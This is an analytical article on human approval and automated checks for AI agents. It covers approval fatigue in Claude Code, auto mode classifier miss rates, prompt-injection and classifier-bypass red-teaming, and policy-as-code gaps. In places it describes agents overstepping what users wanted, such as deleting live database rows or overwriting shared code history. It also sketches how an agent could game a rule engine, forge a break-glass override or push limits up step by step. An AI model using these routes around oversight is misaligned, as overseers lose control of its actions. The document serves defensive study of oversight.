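In Malik's scheme of five generations, AWS's agent belonged to the fourth when it launched, because it gave advice and people made the decisions. Since August it has been harder to place, because a person still approves every change, as in the fourth generation, but the agent now carries it out, which Malik reserves for the fifth. Malik cites surveys in which fewer than 15% of enterprises have achieved meaningful autonomy in their operations, though the market guide he refers to dates from 2024, before these products existed. He expects the full transition to take an organization 18 to 24 months.

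AWS now encourages its customers to make that move. At its annual conference in Las Vegas on 1 December, the company presented a framework for agents that do more complex work across teams. Marc Brooker, a senior AWS engineer, told Mint, an Indian business newspaper, that the framework keeps humans "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Managers define what an agent may do and which data it may access. Mint reports that Microsoft took a similar approach on 17 November, when it introduced more sophisticated agents for Azure under the name Autopilot.

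AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that many companies still have people approve agents' actions one at a time and that this limits the technology's usefulness, according to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. Earlier that year, after its own outages, Amazon had added an approval step for its engineers. The two positions are compatible if the limits on agents are good enough. But AWS bills for its DevOps Agent by the second, so it also has a commercial interest in customers letting agents run for longer.

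Garman gave a calculation to explain why customers hesitate, which ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports. If an agent makes an error in 0.1% of its steps, the chance that it completes 1,000 steps without any error is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or 37% (Garman said about 35%). This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices and corrects one, so it probably overstates the problem for agents that check their results. The same arithmetic shows why approving each step is unattractive. If a reviewer caught half the errors, the chance of a run without an uncaught error would rise to about 61%. But at 30 seconds per step, the review would take more than eight hours.

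AWS's new service, Greenlight, turns a customer's written rules into logical statements and checks an agent's actions against them. It enforces the rules outside the software that runs the agent, so the agent cannot switch them off. AWS says this method can prove that an agent will never break a specified rule, but the proof would cover only the rules as the service has translated them. A rule that lets an agent replace a faulty environment would not stop it from replacing one that customers are using. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, AWS also announced a way to give every agent its own verifiable identity, so that an agent need not use an employee's permissions.

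The DevOps Agent has a successor, AWS Ops Agent. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, an automatically written news alert, reports that the new agent is generally available, reviews changes before release, and helps investigate and resolve faults. The word "helps" leaves open whether customers can now let it make repairs without approval.

Some large customers are moving more slowly than AWS's announcements suggest. At the same conference, Delta Air Lines' chief architect said the airline's agents still operate under human supervision. Delta also built a switch that cuts off traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a set threshold. Cox Automotive, which sells software and services to car dealers, paused its wider use of AI until it had built controls on agents' identities and actions.

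## When human approval becomes a rubber stamp

Delta's supervisors and Amazon's senior engineers can prevent harm only by refusing harmful requests, and an approval rate doesn't show whether they do. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses only those ten approves 99.9% of the requests, but so does a reviewer who reads nothing and refuses ten harmless ones by accident.

### Catch rate minus false-alarm rate

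To tell these two reviewers apart, a company needs the catch rate and also the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a test of AI models that review software patches, uses a measure called Youden's J, which works out as

J = catch rate − false-alarm rate

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. Reviewers whose refusals are unrelated to harm have a J of 0, whether they approve everything or toss a coin for each request. A rubber stamp has a J close to 0 and refuses almost nothing.

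When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good reviewer refuses are harmless. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones has a J of 0.79. Of the 10,000 requests, this reviewer refuses eight harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. Colleagues will complain about the 100 and may never learn what the eight would have done, so the reviewer has a strong incentive to refuse fewer requests.

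Attention is also limited. Someone who supervises a busy agent might get 300 requests a day. Reviewing them takes five hours at one minute each, or 25 minutes at five seconds each. Five seconds is long enough to see that a command deletes something but not to find out what depends on it. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who spends a minute on each reads for an average of nearly 17 hours per harmful request.

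### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on its user's computer and used to ask permission for most of them by default. In August, Anthropic published a study of how well people answer these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

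The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. In this setting, an AI classifier decides whether to allow or block an action, instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

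| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That catch rate is little more than half a percentage point higher than the classifier's alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so careless testers may account for a larger share of the later results.

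### What users approve and what they reject

Outside the study, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, gave the figure as 93%. Neither number proves carelessness, because most prompts are for routine commands. The 3% that users refuse does allow a rough estimate of J. If nearly all ordinary prompts are harmless, the false-alarm rate is close to 3%. The testers refused dangerous commands about four and a half times as often, which gives a J of about 0.11. After 50 prompts, they refused only 5% of dangerous commands and J falls to about 0.02, low enough to call their approval a rubber stamp. The estimate is rough because the testers and the users are different people, and because users also refuse harmless commands when they want the work done another way.

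Many users have stopped answering prompts at all. As of June, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. Altogether, 62% had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

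These users do seem to read plans. They reject 39% of those Claude presents before starting work. Some rejected plans may be clumsy rather than dangerous, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

Developers also treat code and commands differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code would not reveal it. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than other developers, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and see more approval prompts. The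 sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

Approval prompts are part of the problem because they can be too frequent or tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a Python file called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt shows only the file's name, so spending longer on it would not help unless the user opened the file to read the code.

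People who stop approving every action may still be watching. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. They had shifted from approving each action to monitoring the agent's work. An interruption can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it usually comes too late to stop a command that deletes something in a second.

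### How an automatic approver decides

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. File reads and text searches go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project's folder, which the user can review and undo later. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier. A quick first pass decides whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about the same material at more length and can overrule the first.

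The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a plausible excuse might lead the classifier to allow an action it should block. It also removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

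In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what a user wanted. The first pass alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

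In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to Claude overwriting the code's shared history.

The table applies these rates to the example of 10,000 requests for both kinds of reviewer. The human column uses the testers' catch rate and the users' 3% refusal rate, and the auto mode column uses the August catch rate and the March false-alarm rate.

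| | People | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that pass, out of 10 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 9,990 | about 300 | about 40 |

The number of harmful requests, ten, is an assumption, but changing it would not change the ranking. On these figures auto mode is better on both counts, with a J of about 0.89. It is roughly 220 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. At the March miss rate, 1.7 harmful requests would pass instead of 1.1.

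### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. The company designed the study of testers, chose the dangerous commands and built the classifier. It reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the rate in the human column above comes from a different group.

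The testers had little reason to care what happened to the computer. A developer whose own work is at risk might read more carefully, although the standing permissions suggest that many do not. But the testers knew someone was watching them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and cautious people may use manual approval for their riskiest work. Flagged sessions also aren't typical, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm overall.

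Outside firms tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without permission checks, so this result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, which suggests that such a reviewer can stop most attacks that get past the model.

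An attacker can also reuse whatever gets past a classifier. Different people overlook different things, but millions of sessions may depend on the same classifier, so a command that gets past it in one may well get past it in the others. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* relays a related objection from Willison, who distrusts AI-based protection against planted instructions because its decisions can vary, unlike those of a fixed rule.

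People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules beforehand. The group that set rules let through 148 of 245 such actions, blocking about 40%. Yan reports that the group approving each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, or about 60%, and the group with the AI reviewer blocked 14.5 points more, or about 54%. The groups were small, so the difference between these last two could easily be chance.

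The gap between 60% and 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants practiced on examples first, then answered only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in words. Participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, so refusing was a normal part of the task. In Anthropic's study, a single dangerous command appeared among many harmless ones, which is closer to real work. Yan's result suggests that people can judge an agent's actions when the prompts are few and clear, but it does not show that they would keep doing so for 300 prompts a day.

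An automatic approver may also be checking whether an action is what the user wants, rather than whether it is harmful. *Ajar* (2026), a test of permission systems for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call its testers presented when the instruction came in the user's own message. That is reasonable for a tool meant to do what its user wants, although Anthropic says it designed auto mode never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside party. But a classifier that mainly compares actions with the user's wishes offers little protection against a harmful user. If someone asks an agent to start 50 copies of Llama 3 70B for a fraud scheme without mentioning the fraud, the commands match the request.

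Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In its March article, it described the classifier as no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, leaves auto mode when a session touches live cloud infrastructure and checks each call by hand, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic's advice is consistent with the 13.6% figure, which measures people clicking through a long series of prompts. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for engineers who review a few dangerous changes in their own systems, so the advice rests more on judgment than on measurement.

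### Older research on people and machines

Psychologists and security researchers had described much of this before coding agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarizes research on browser warnings and security dialogs, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. A tired reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading is showing this effect, called habituation. Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's suggestions, even when people could have judged better alone. It can lead a reviewer to read a command, have doubts and approve it anyway because the agent seems competent. Fewer prompts would not necessarily help with automation bias.

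Expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. This is a small group, but the result casts doubt on the common hope that a senior reviewer will notice what the tool missed. Amazon's rule on senior sign-off is based on the same hope.

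Hospitals have a similar problem with prompts. Prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions, and doctors override many of the warnings. As with approvals, the override rate alone proves little, because a doctor may be right to ignore a warning about a combination the patient has taken safely for years. To find out whether the warnings work, a hospital has to compare how often doctors override important warnings with how often they override trivial ones.

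*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so something other than agents probably caused the change.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Users reject 39% of plans but 3% of commands, which suggests asking them to approve plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes this as the purpose of Claude Code's plan mode, in which the user can edit and approve the whole course of action before anything happens. For a cloud service, an engineer might decide once whether to raise the maximum from 6 copies of Llama 3 70B to 12 for two weeks. The request would list the additional hardware (up to 12 accelerators), the cost (roughly $20,000 at $5 per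 accelerator-hour), and the steps to reverse the change. Reviewing three such requests a day, at 20 minutes each, would take an hour, compared with five hours for 300 commands. Seeing the cost also gives the engineer a reason to ask what the extra copies are for.

Reviewers still object to larger pieces of work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after coding agents arrived, code reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often led to revisions. Awan's findings differ, and He and colleagues saw human comments become rarer at the company they studied, so the outcome seems to depend on how a firm organizes its reviews. Chen and Stratton also found that the extra reviewing held back output, which gives managers a reason to cut back on reviews.

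Making decisions larger doesn't remove automation bias. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experienced analysts a realistic statistical task and an AI agent to help. The analysts made four choices about method and then recommended whether a farm advice program should continue. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favored. The analysts did not know this, and the agent argued honestly for that option. The analysts chose the agent's option on method 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, but in only 6% when it agreed.

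The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favored expanding the program, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favored the alternative, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.069). According to Mediafax, the researchers explained that the recommendation depended more on the numerical result and on a threshold set for the program. But the choices about method help determine the numerical result. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's random preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, but it does mean that the analysts contributed less of their own judgment than they seem to have realized. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

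An engineer who approves the plan for 12 copies could be in the same position if the agent also produced the forecast that 12 are needed. Making the approver do more work may help. For example, the company could require the engineer to estimate the number of copies from the service's own records before seeing the agent's figure, and to explain any change of mind in writing. This takes time, so it is practical only if there are few such decisions. The plan does not list every command the agent will run, so the company still needs a classifier or a fixed limit to check that the agent keeps to it.

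A company can also measure its approvers as Anthropic measured the testers, by occasionally planting a request they should refuse and making sure approving it has no effect. Twenty planted requests a year would be enough to distinguish an approver who catches most from one who catches almost none. The company would also need to count how many harmless requests each approver refuses.

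## Rules written as code compared with case-by-case approval

A company can use an AI classifier or policy-as-code to check the commands that carry out an approved plan. Policy-as-code is a set of machine-readable rules that software applies to every request. Unlike a classifier's judgments, these rules stay fixed until someone changes them.

The older method is to build the rules into each program that needs them. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cedar* that such rules are easy to get wrong and hard to audit, because an auditor has to read the program to find out who may do what. They attribute four of the 25 most serious security weaknesses of 2023 to these mistakes.

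### From request to decision

With policy-as-code, a separate program called a policy engine makes the decision:

1. The program that receives a request turns it into structured data, meaning named fields with values, such as "accelerators: 16".
2. It sends this data to the engine.
3. The engine compares the fields with the rules and with any other records the rules mention, such as a staff directory. It answers that the request may proceed, must not proceed, or has to wait for a person.
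4. The program that asked carries out the answer.

Open Policy Agent (OPA), a prominent open-source engine, decides whether to allow a request but leaves enforcement to the program that received it. OPA therefore protects a system only if that program checks every request with it and acts on the decision. Cedar, which AWS developed, is a language and engine for rules about who may do what. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something always overrides one that permits it.

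These tools can act at several points before a job runs. For example, to start a job on a Kubernetes cluster that its company rents from AWS, an agent first has to call a tool that submits jobs. If the company uses AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, the call goes through a gateway that can check it against Cedar rules. These rules are outside the agent's code, so rewriting the agent does not change them. AWS made this feature generally available in March, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). If the agent instead edits an infrastructure-as-code file, the deployment pipeline can use OPA to check the file before creating any machines.

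The next checkpoint is Kubernetes admission control. Kubernetes first checks who is making a request and whether they may make that kind of request. Admission control then checks what the request contains, and any one rule can reject it. This happens before Kubernetes stores the request, so a rejected job never reaches the scheduler. Ordinary permissions are too coarse for such checks. As Podala Narasimha points out, they can let an agent change the number of copies of a program but cannot stop it from choosing zero. However, admission control does not apply to requests that only read data, so it could not stop an agent from reading a password stored in the cluster.

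If the cluster runs out of room, its software may request another machine from AWS, where service control policies apply. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these policies limit what anyone in an organization's accounts may do but never grant permissions. A policy that forbids GPU machines therefore stops even an administrator who holds every permission within an account. The policy does not apply to the organization's management account or to the special roles that AWS services use.

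A company also has to choose what happens when a check fails to run. Kubernetes can use an outside service to check software images, and its example settings let every request through if that service fails. This keeps the cluster working, but it also means that anyone who can crash the service can bypass the check.

### One rule and three requests

Suppose a company adopts this rule for its cluster: a job may start only if it is limited to 64 accelerators, has a named human owner and expires within 72 hours. The company then receives three job requests.

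| | Model test | Training run | Model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 16 | 96 | 64 |
| Owner | Ana Ruiz | training-bot | Ben Cole |
| Expires after | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Purpose | Puts test questions to a new model | Trains a speech model | Runs 32 copies of Llama 3 70B that take instructions from an address outside the company |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

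The model test meets all three conditions. The training run fails two of them, because it would use too many accelerators and its owner is a program. The engine can return both reasons, which helps an honest engineer correct the request. But it also shows an agent trying to get the job run by any means that it should request 64 accelerators and enter a person's name as the owner.

The request for the model service meets every condition exactly. But suppose an agent submitted it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, while Ben Cole was on leave and unaware of it. At $5 per accelerator-hour, the job would cost about $23,000 before it expired. A colleague who read the request would probably ask what the outside address was and call Ben Cole. The rule doesn't cover purposes, addresses or whether the owner agreed, so the engine would allow the job.

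The company can add conditions. It could refuse jobs that take instructions from outside, or bring back human sign-off by requiring the owner to confirm. Each condition covers only a danger that somebody has already thought of.

Even the three original conditions are harder to write than they look. In OPA, a comparison with a missing field is neither true nor false. If the company writes "refuse if accelerators exceed 64" and allows everything else, a request that leaves out the number will pass. The rule "allow only if accelerators are at most 64" would refuse that request.

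The limit on accelerators also applies to each job separately, so ten jobs can use 640. To limit the total, the company needs a quota, which Kubernetes can enforce for each namespace, a section of the cluster that typically belongs to one team. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* describes how the quota check blocks a new deployment that would exceed the namespace's threshold. Adding up jobs is harder when they are spread over several accounts.

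An owner's name proves little unless the engine looks it up in the staff directory, and even then it proves only that the person exists. Admission control checks that the request contains an expiry time, but other software has to stop the job then, and the agent can submit an identical job afterward.

A rule can also miss some ways of making the same change. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives a one-line rule, "object.spec.replicas <= 5", that limits a deployment to five copies whenever someone creates or updates it. Kubernetes treats the command for changing the number of copies as a separate resource, so a rule that lists only the deployment would not apply when an autoscaler raises the number from five to 50. Podala Narasimha's sample rule lists both resources.

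### What each method does better

| | Rules as code | Sign-off on each request |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every request that passes the checkpoint | As many as people have time to read |
| Speed | Usually milliseconds | Minutes to days |
| Consistency | The same request gets the same answer | Depends on the reviewer and the hour |
| Unforeseen cases | Missed, unless a condition happens to cover them | A reviewer may notice them |
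| Accountability | Leads to whoever wrote and approved the rule | Leads to whoever approved the request |
| Cost per decision | Almost nothing once the rule exists | A person's time, every time |

The best argument for rules is that the 10,000th request of the day gets the same check as the first. If a person had spent one minute reviewing each task, Google's busiest cells in 2015 would each have needed more than 10,000 reviewers working at once. Cedar, a policy language, typically takes less than a millisecond per decision, according to *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* (2023). In tests by Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, Cedar was roughly 43 to 81 times faster than OPA's language, Rego. This difference hardly matters for starting jobs, because both are far faster than a person.

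If an engineer spends 80 hours writing and testing a rule that replaces five hours of review a day, the rule saves that much time in 16 working days. After that, the main work is keeping it up to date.

Applying a rule consistently is an advantage when the rule is right, but if the rule has a gap, an agent can use it repeatedly, just as it can with a classifier. A rule also depends on the accuracy of its data. In June, AWS let AgentCore customers base rules on the results of its content checks, which look for things such as exposed sensitive information, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). If a check's result is wrong, the rule still applies it.

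People handle unforeseen requests better than rules do. Podala Narasimha concedes that a rule can forbid arguments known to be bad but cannot judge whether a permitted action is wise. A reviewer can call Ben Cole, remember last month's incident or ask why a speech model needs 96 accelerators. This helps only if the reviewer reads the request, and most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

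People can also approve a harmless exception, such as an urgent job that needs 65 accelerators. To allow for such exceptions, many companies add an emergency override to their rules, which engineers call "breaking the glass". Kubernetes lets a requester attach a note to a job with the words "break-glass" and a ticket number. It passes the note to the service that decides whether to allow the job, but does not validate it. Unless that service checks that the ticket exists and that a person approved it, an agent can use the override by writing the note itself.

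Sign-off seems better for accountability because someone agreed to the particular job, which makes it easier to find a responsible person afterwards. If the model service did harm under the rule, investigators could use logs to find the rule that allowed it and the rule's history to find its author, but nobody would have decided that this particular job was acceptable. A signature does not prevent harm, though, if the signer did not read the request.

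A company can combine the two methods. It could keep the limit of 64 and add a condition that holds a job for human review if it asks for more than 32 accelerators or takes instructions from outside. The model service would meet this condition. If 5% of 300 daily requests did, the reviewer would get 15 a day, which would take an hour and a quarter at five minutes each.

### Who may change the rules

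Once rules decide most requests, the people who can change the rules have more power than any reviewer. Adding a zero to a limit of 64 raises it to 640 for every later job.

Only a cluster administrator may define admission rules in Kubernetes. But Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* shows that someone can weaken a rule without editing its text:

- A rule does nothing until a separate setting, called a binding, applies it to part of the cluster. The binding also determines whether a violation leads to a refusal, a warning or only an entry in the log. Changing "Deny" to "Warn" removes the limit and leaves the rule looking the same.
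- A binding can select namespaces by their labels. Anyone with full access to a namespace can delete most of its labels, and the rule then no longer applies there.
- The number 64 may be in a separate settings file, so that administrators can adjust it easily. Anyone who can edit that file can raise the limit.

The staff directory needs protection too, because anyone who can add an entry can invent an owner. On AWS, an administrator who switches off service control policies detaches all of them at once, and switching the feature back on does not reattach them.

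Tightening a rule also has limits. Kubernetes applies a new rule only to later requests, so lowering the maximum from 64 accelerators to 32 does not stop a job already using 64. A rule that is too strict can lock people out of services they need. AWS therefore advises customers to try a service control policy on one or a few accounts before applying it to the whole organization. AWS says companies using AgentCore can first run their rules in a mode that only logs what the rules would have refused.

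AgentCore customers can describe a rule in plain English, and AWS converts the description into Cedar, checks that the rule fits the tool it applies to, and flags rules that are too permissive or too strict. This helps people who cannot write Cedar, but those who also cannot read it have to trust the translation.

Cedar gives reviewers a better way to judge a proposed edit than comparing the old and new text. Its analysis tool turns both versions into logical formulas and searches for a request that one allows and the other refuses. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a to-do-list application where interns may see their own lists but may not create any. When someone rewrites the rules more compactly, the tool finds a request that only the old version allows, from an intern called Aaron to see his own lists. In their tests, the tool answered such questions in an average of 75 milliseconds.

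For the change from 64 to 640, the tool could produce a request for 65 accelerators that only the new version allows. The tool cannot determine whether the company wants to allow that request, so a person still has to decide.

It therefore seems reasonable to let agents propose changes to the rules but not apply them, especially when the rules limit the agent itself. Barnes and colleagues found no product that lets an agent change a pipeline's rules without human approval. Reviewers should expect requests for more freedom, like the wider permissions that agents on GitHub often proposed. An agent or engineer may also ask to raise a limit to 72 accelerators, then 80, then 96, and each step will look small. Comparing every proposal with the original rule as well as the current one would show how far the limit has moved.

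Two people should have to approve any edit that loosens a rule, narrows where it applies or creates a standing exception, because one careless or dishonest administrator could otherwise affect every later request. An agent should not count as one of the two. In an emergency, one person should be able to tighten a rule alone, since waiting for a colleague could do more harm than a temporary lockout. Kubernetes requires only that whoever defines a rule is an administrator. A company that wants two approvals can keep its rules in a shared repository, require both approvals there and let only the deployment pipeline apply the approved changes.

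### A design that mixes rules and sign-off

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper sorts an agent's actions by how much damage they can do and by whether they take place in development (where engineers try things out), staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) or production (the live system).

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (look at logs or settings) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
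| Propose (open a pull request or do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
| Act (change something directly) | Automatic | Goes ahead with a notification | A person approves |
| Delete | A person approves | A person approves | Refused |

In his example, a payment service starts producing errors, and an agent proposes restarting it. A gateway detects that the restart is in production and pauses the call. An engineer receives the reason, the exact command and a preview of its effect, then approves the restart. The approval expires and covers only that command with those values, so an agent with approval to start 12 copies of a service could not start 600. Kubernetes then checks the command again under its own rules, in case someone has misconfigured the gateway.

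The design also limits how many changes an agent may make in a given time and how much it may spend. If an agent's repairs keep failing or the gateway keeps refusing its calls, the system stops the agent and hands the problem to a person. This would also catch an agent that keeps trying variations until one passes.

When the design requires human approval, one engineer's is enough, because the paper has no rule requiring two. Nobody has tested the design. Podala Narasimha works through four imagined attacks and uses his own judgment to rate the protection against ten kinds of threat. He proposes experiments that would add the safeguards one at a time, measure how many attacks succeed, and count the approvals each incident requires, as a rough measure of how soon engineers would tire of giving them.

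The paper's sample code does not quite match its table. The table lets an agent make changes in development automatically. The sample gateway rule permits restarts and changes to the number of copies of a service only in production, with approval, and refuses anything it does not expressly permit. An agent could therefore restart the live payment service with an engineer's approval but could not restart a test copy at all. The paper presents its rules as illustrations, and a trial run would soon expose the mismatch, but the mismatch shows how easily written rules can depart from what their author meant.

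The sample rules are also meant to prevent outages. Both the gateway rule and the Kubernetes rule forbid an agent to reduce a service to zero copies, but neither sets a maximum. An agent would need one engineer's approval to go from 6 copies of Llama 3 70B to 600 in production. The table requires no approval in development, where only the cluster's quotas, the agent's spending limit and the supply of accelerators would limit the increase.

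## AI research agents on the laboratories' own clusters

Research clusters at AI companies are much like the development column in Podala Narasimha's table, where an agent may change things without asking. On these clusters, agents write experiments, start them and restart the ones that crash. The company has already bought or leased the machines, so a new experiment doesn't require an order to a cloud provider. The limit on a job is usually the number of accelerators its team may use.

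### How a company divides its accelerators

AI companies publish little about how they allocate their accelerators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), rates such data as highly sensitive because competitors could use it to infer how much computing power a company has and how productive its research is.

The paper mentions some of the decisions involved, and they match how other shared clusters work. Leaders divide the accelerators among large projects, such as training the next model, serving customers and research. Each research team has a share. Researchers start jobs within their team's share, and a scheduler assigns the jobs to machines. A large training run needs a separate sign-off. Chan and colleagues write that pre-training, the first stage of building a model, takes months of planning and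 reserved hardware.

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators. Its leaders reserve 60,000 for the next model, 25,000 for customers and 15,000 for research. One research team gets 1,000 of the 15,000, and each member may use up to 128 at once. Without asking anyone, a member could start 64 copies of Llama 3 70B that use two accelerators each. Running them for a day would cost about $15,000 at $5 per accelerator-hour.

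A training run of the size Heim and Egan described, 48,000 H100s for 60 days, is far beyond any team's share. Somebody would have to take the accelerators from other projects, so leaders would almost certainly hear about it, whoever proposed it.

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* For research that AI itself drove, the share was about 12%. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

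### What agents do with a researcher's share

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text that its researchers' coding agents produce by type of work. In January most of it was code. By August every type had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of running experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. However, the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a one-line instruction to repeat an experiment with ten times the data could commit hundreds of accelerators.

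Agents also repair the cluster. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging option was causing the crashes. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken a person two to three days. The engineer approved the investigation and the access, but Claude chose the individual tests.

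In April 2026, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's score alone and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60% and 80%, for example, reaching 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

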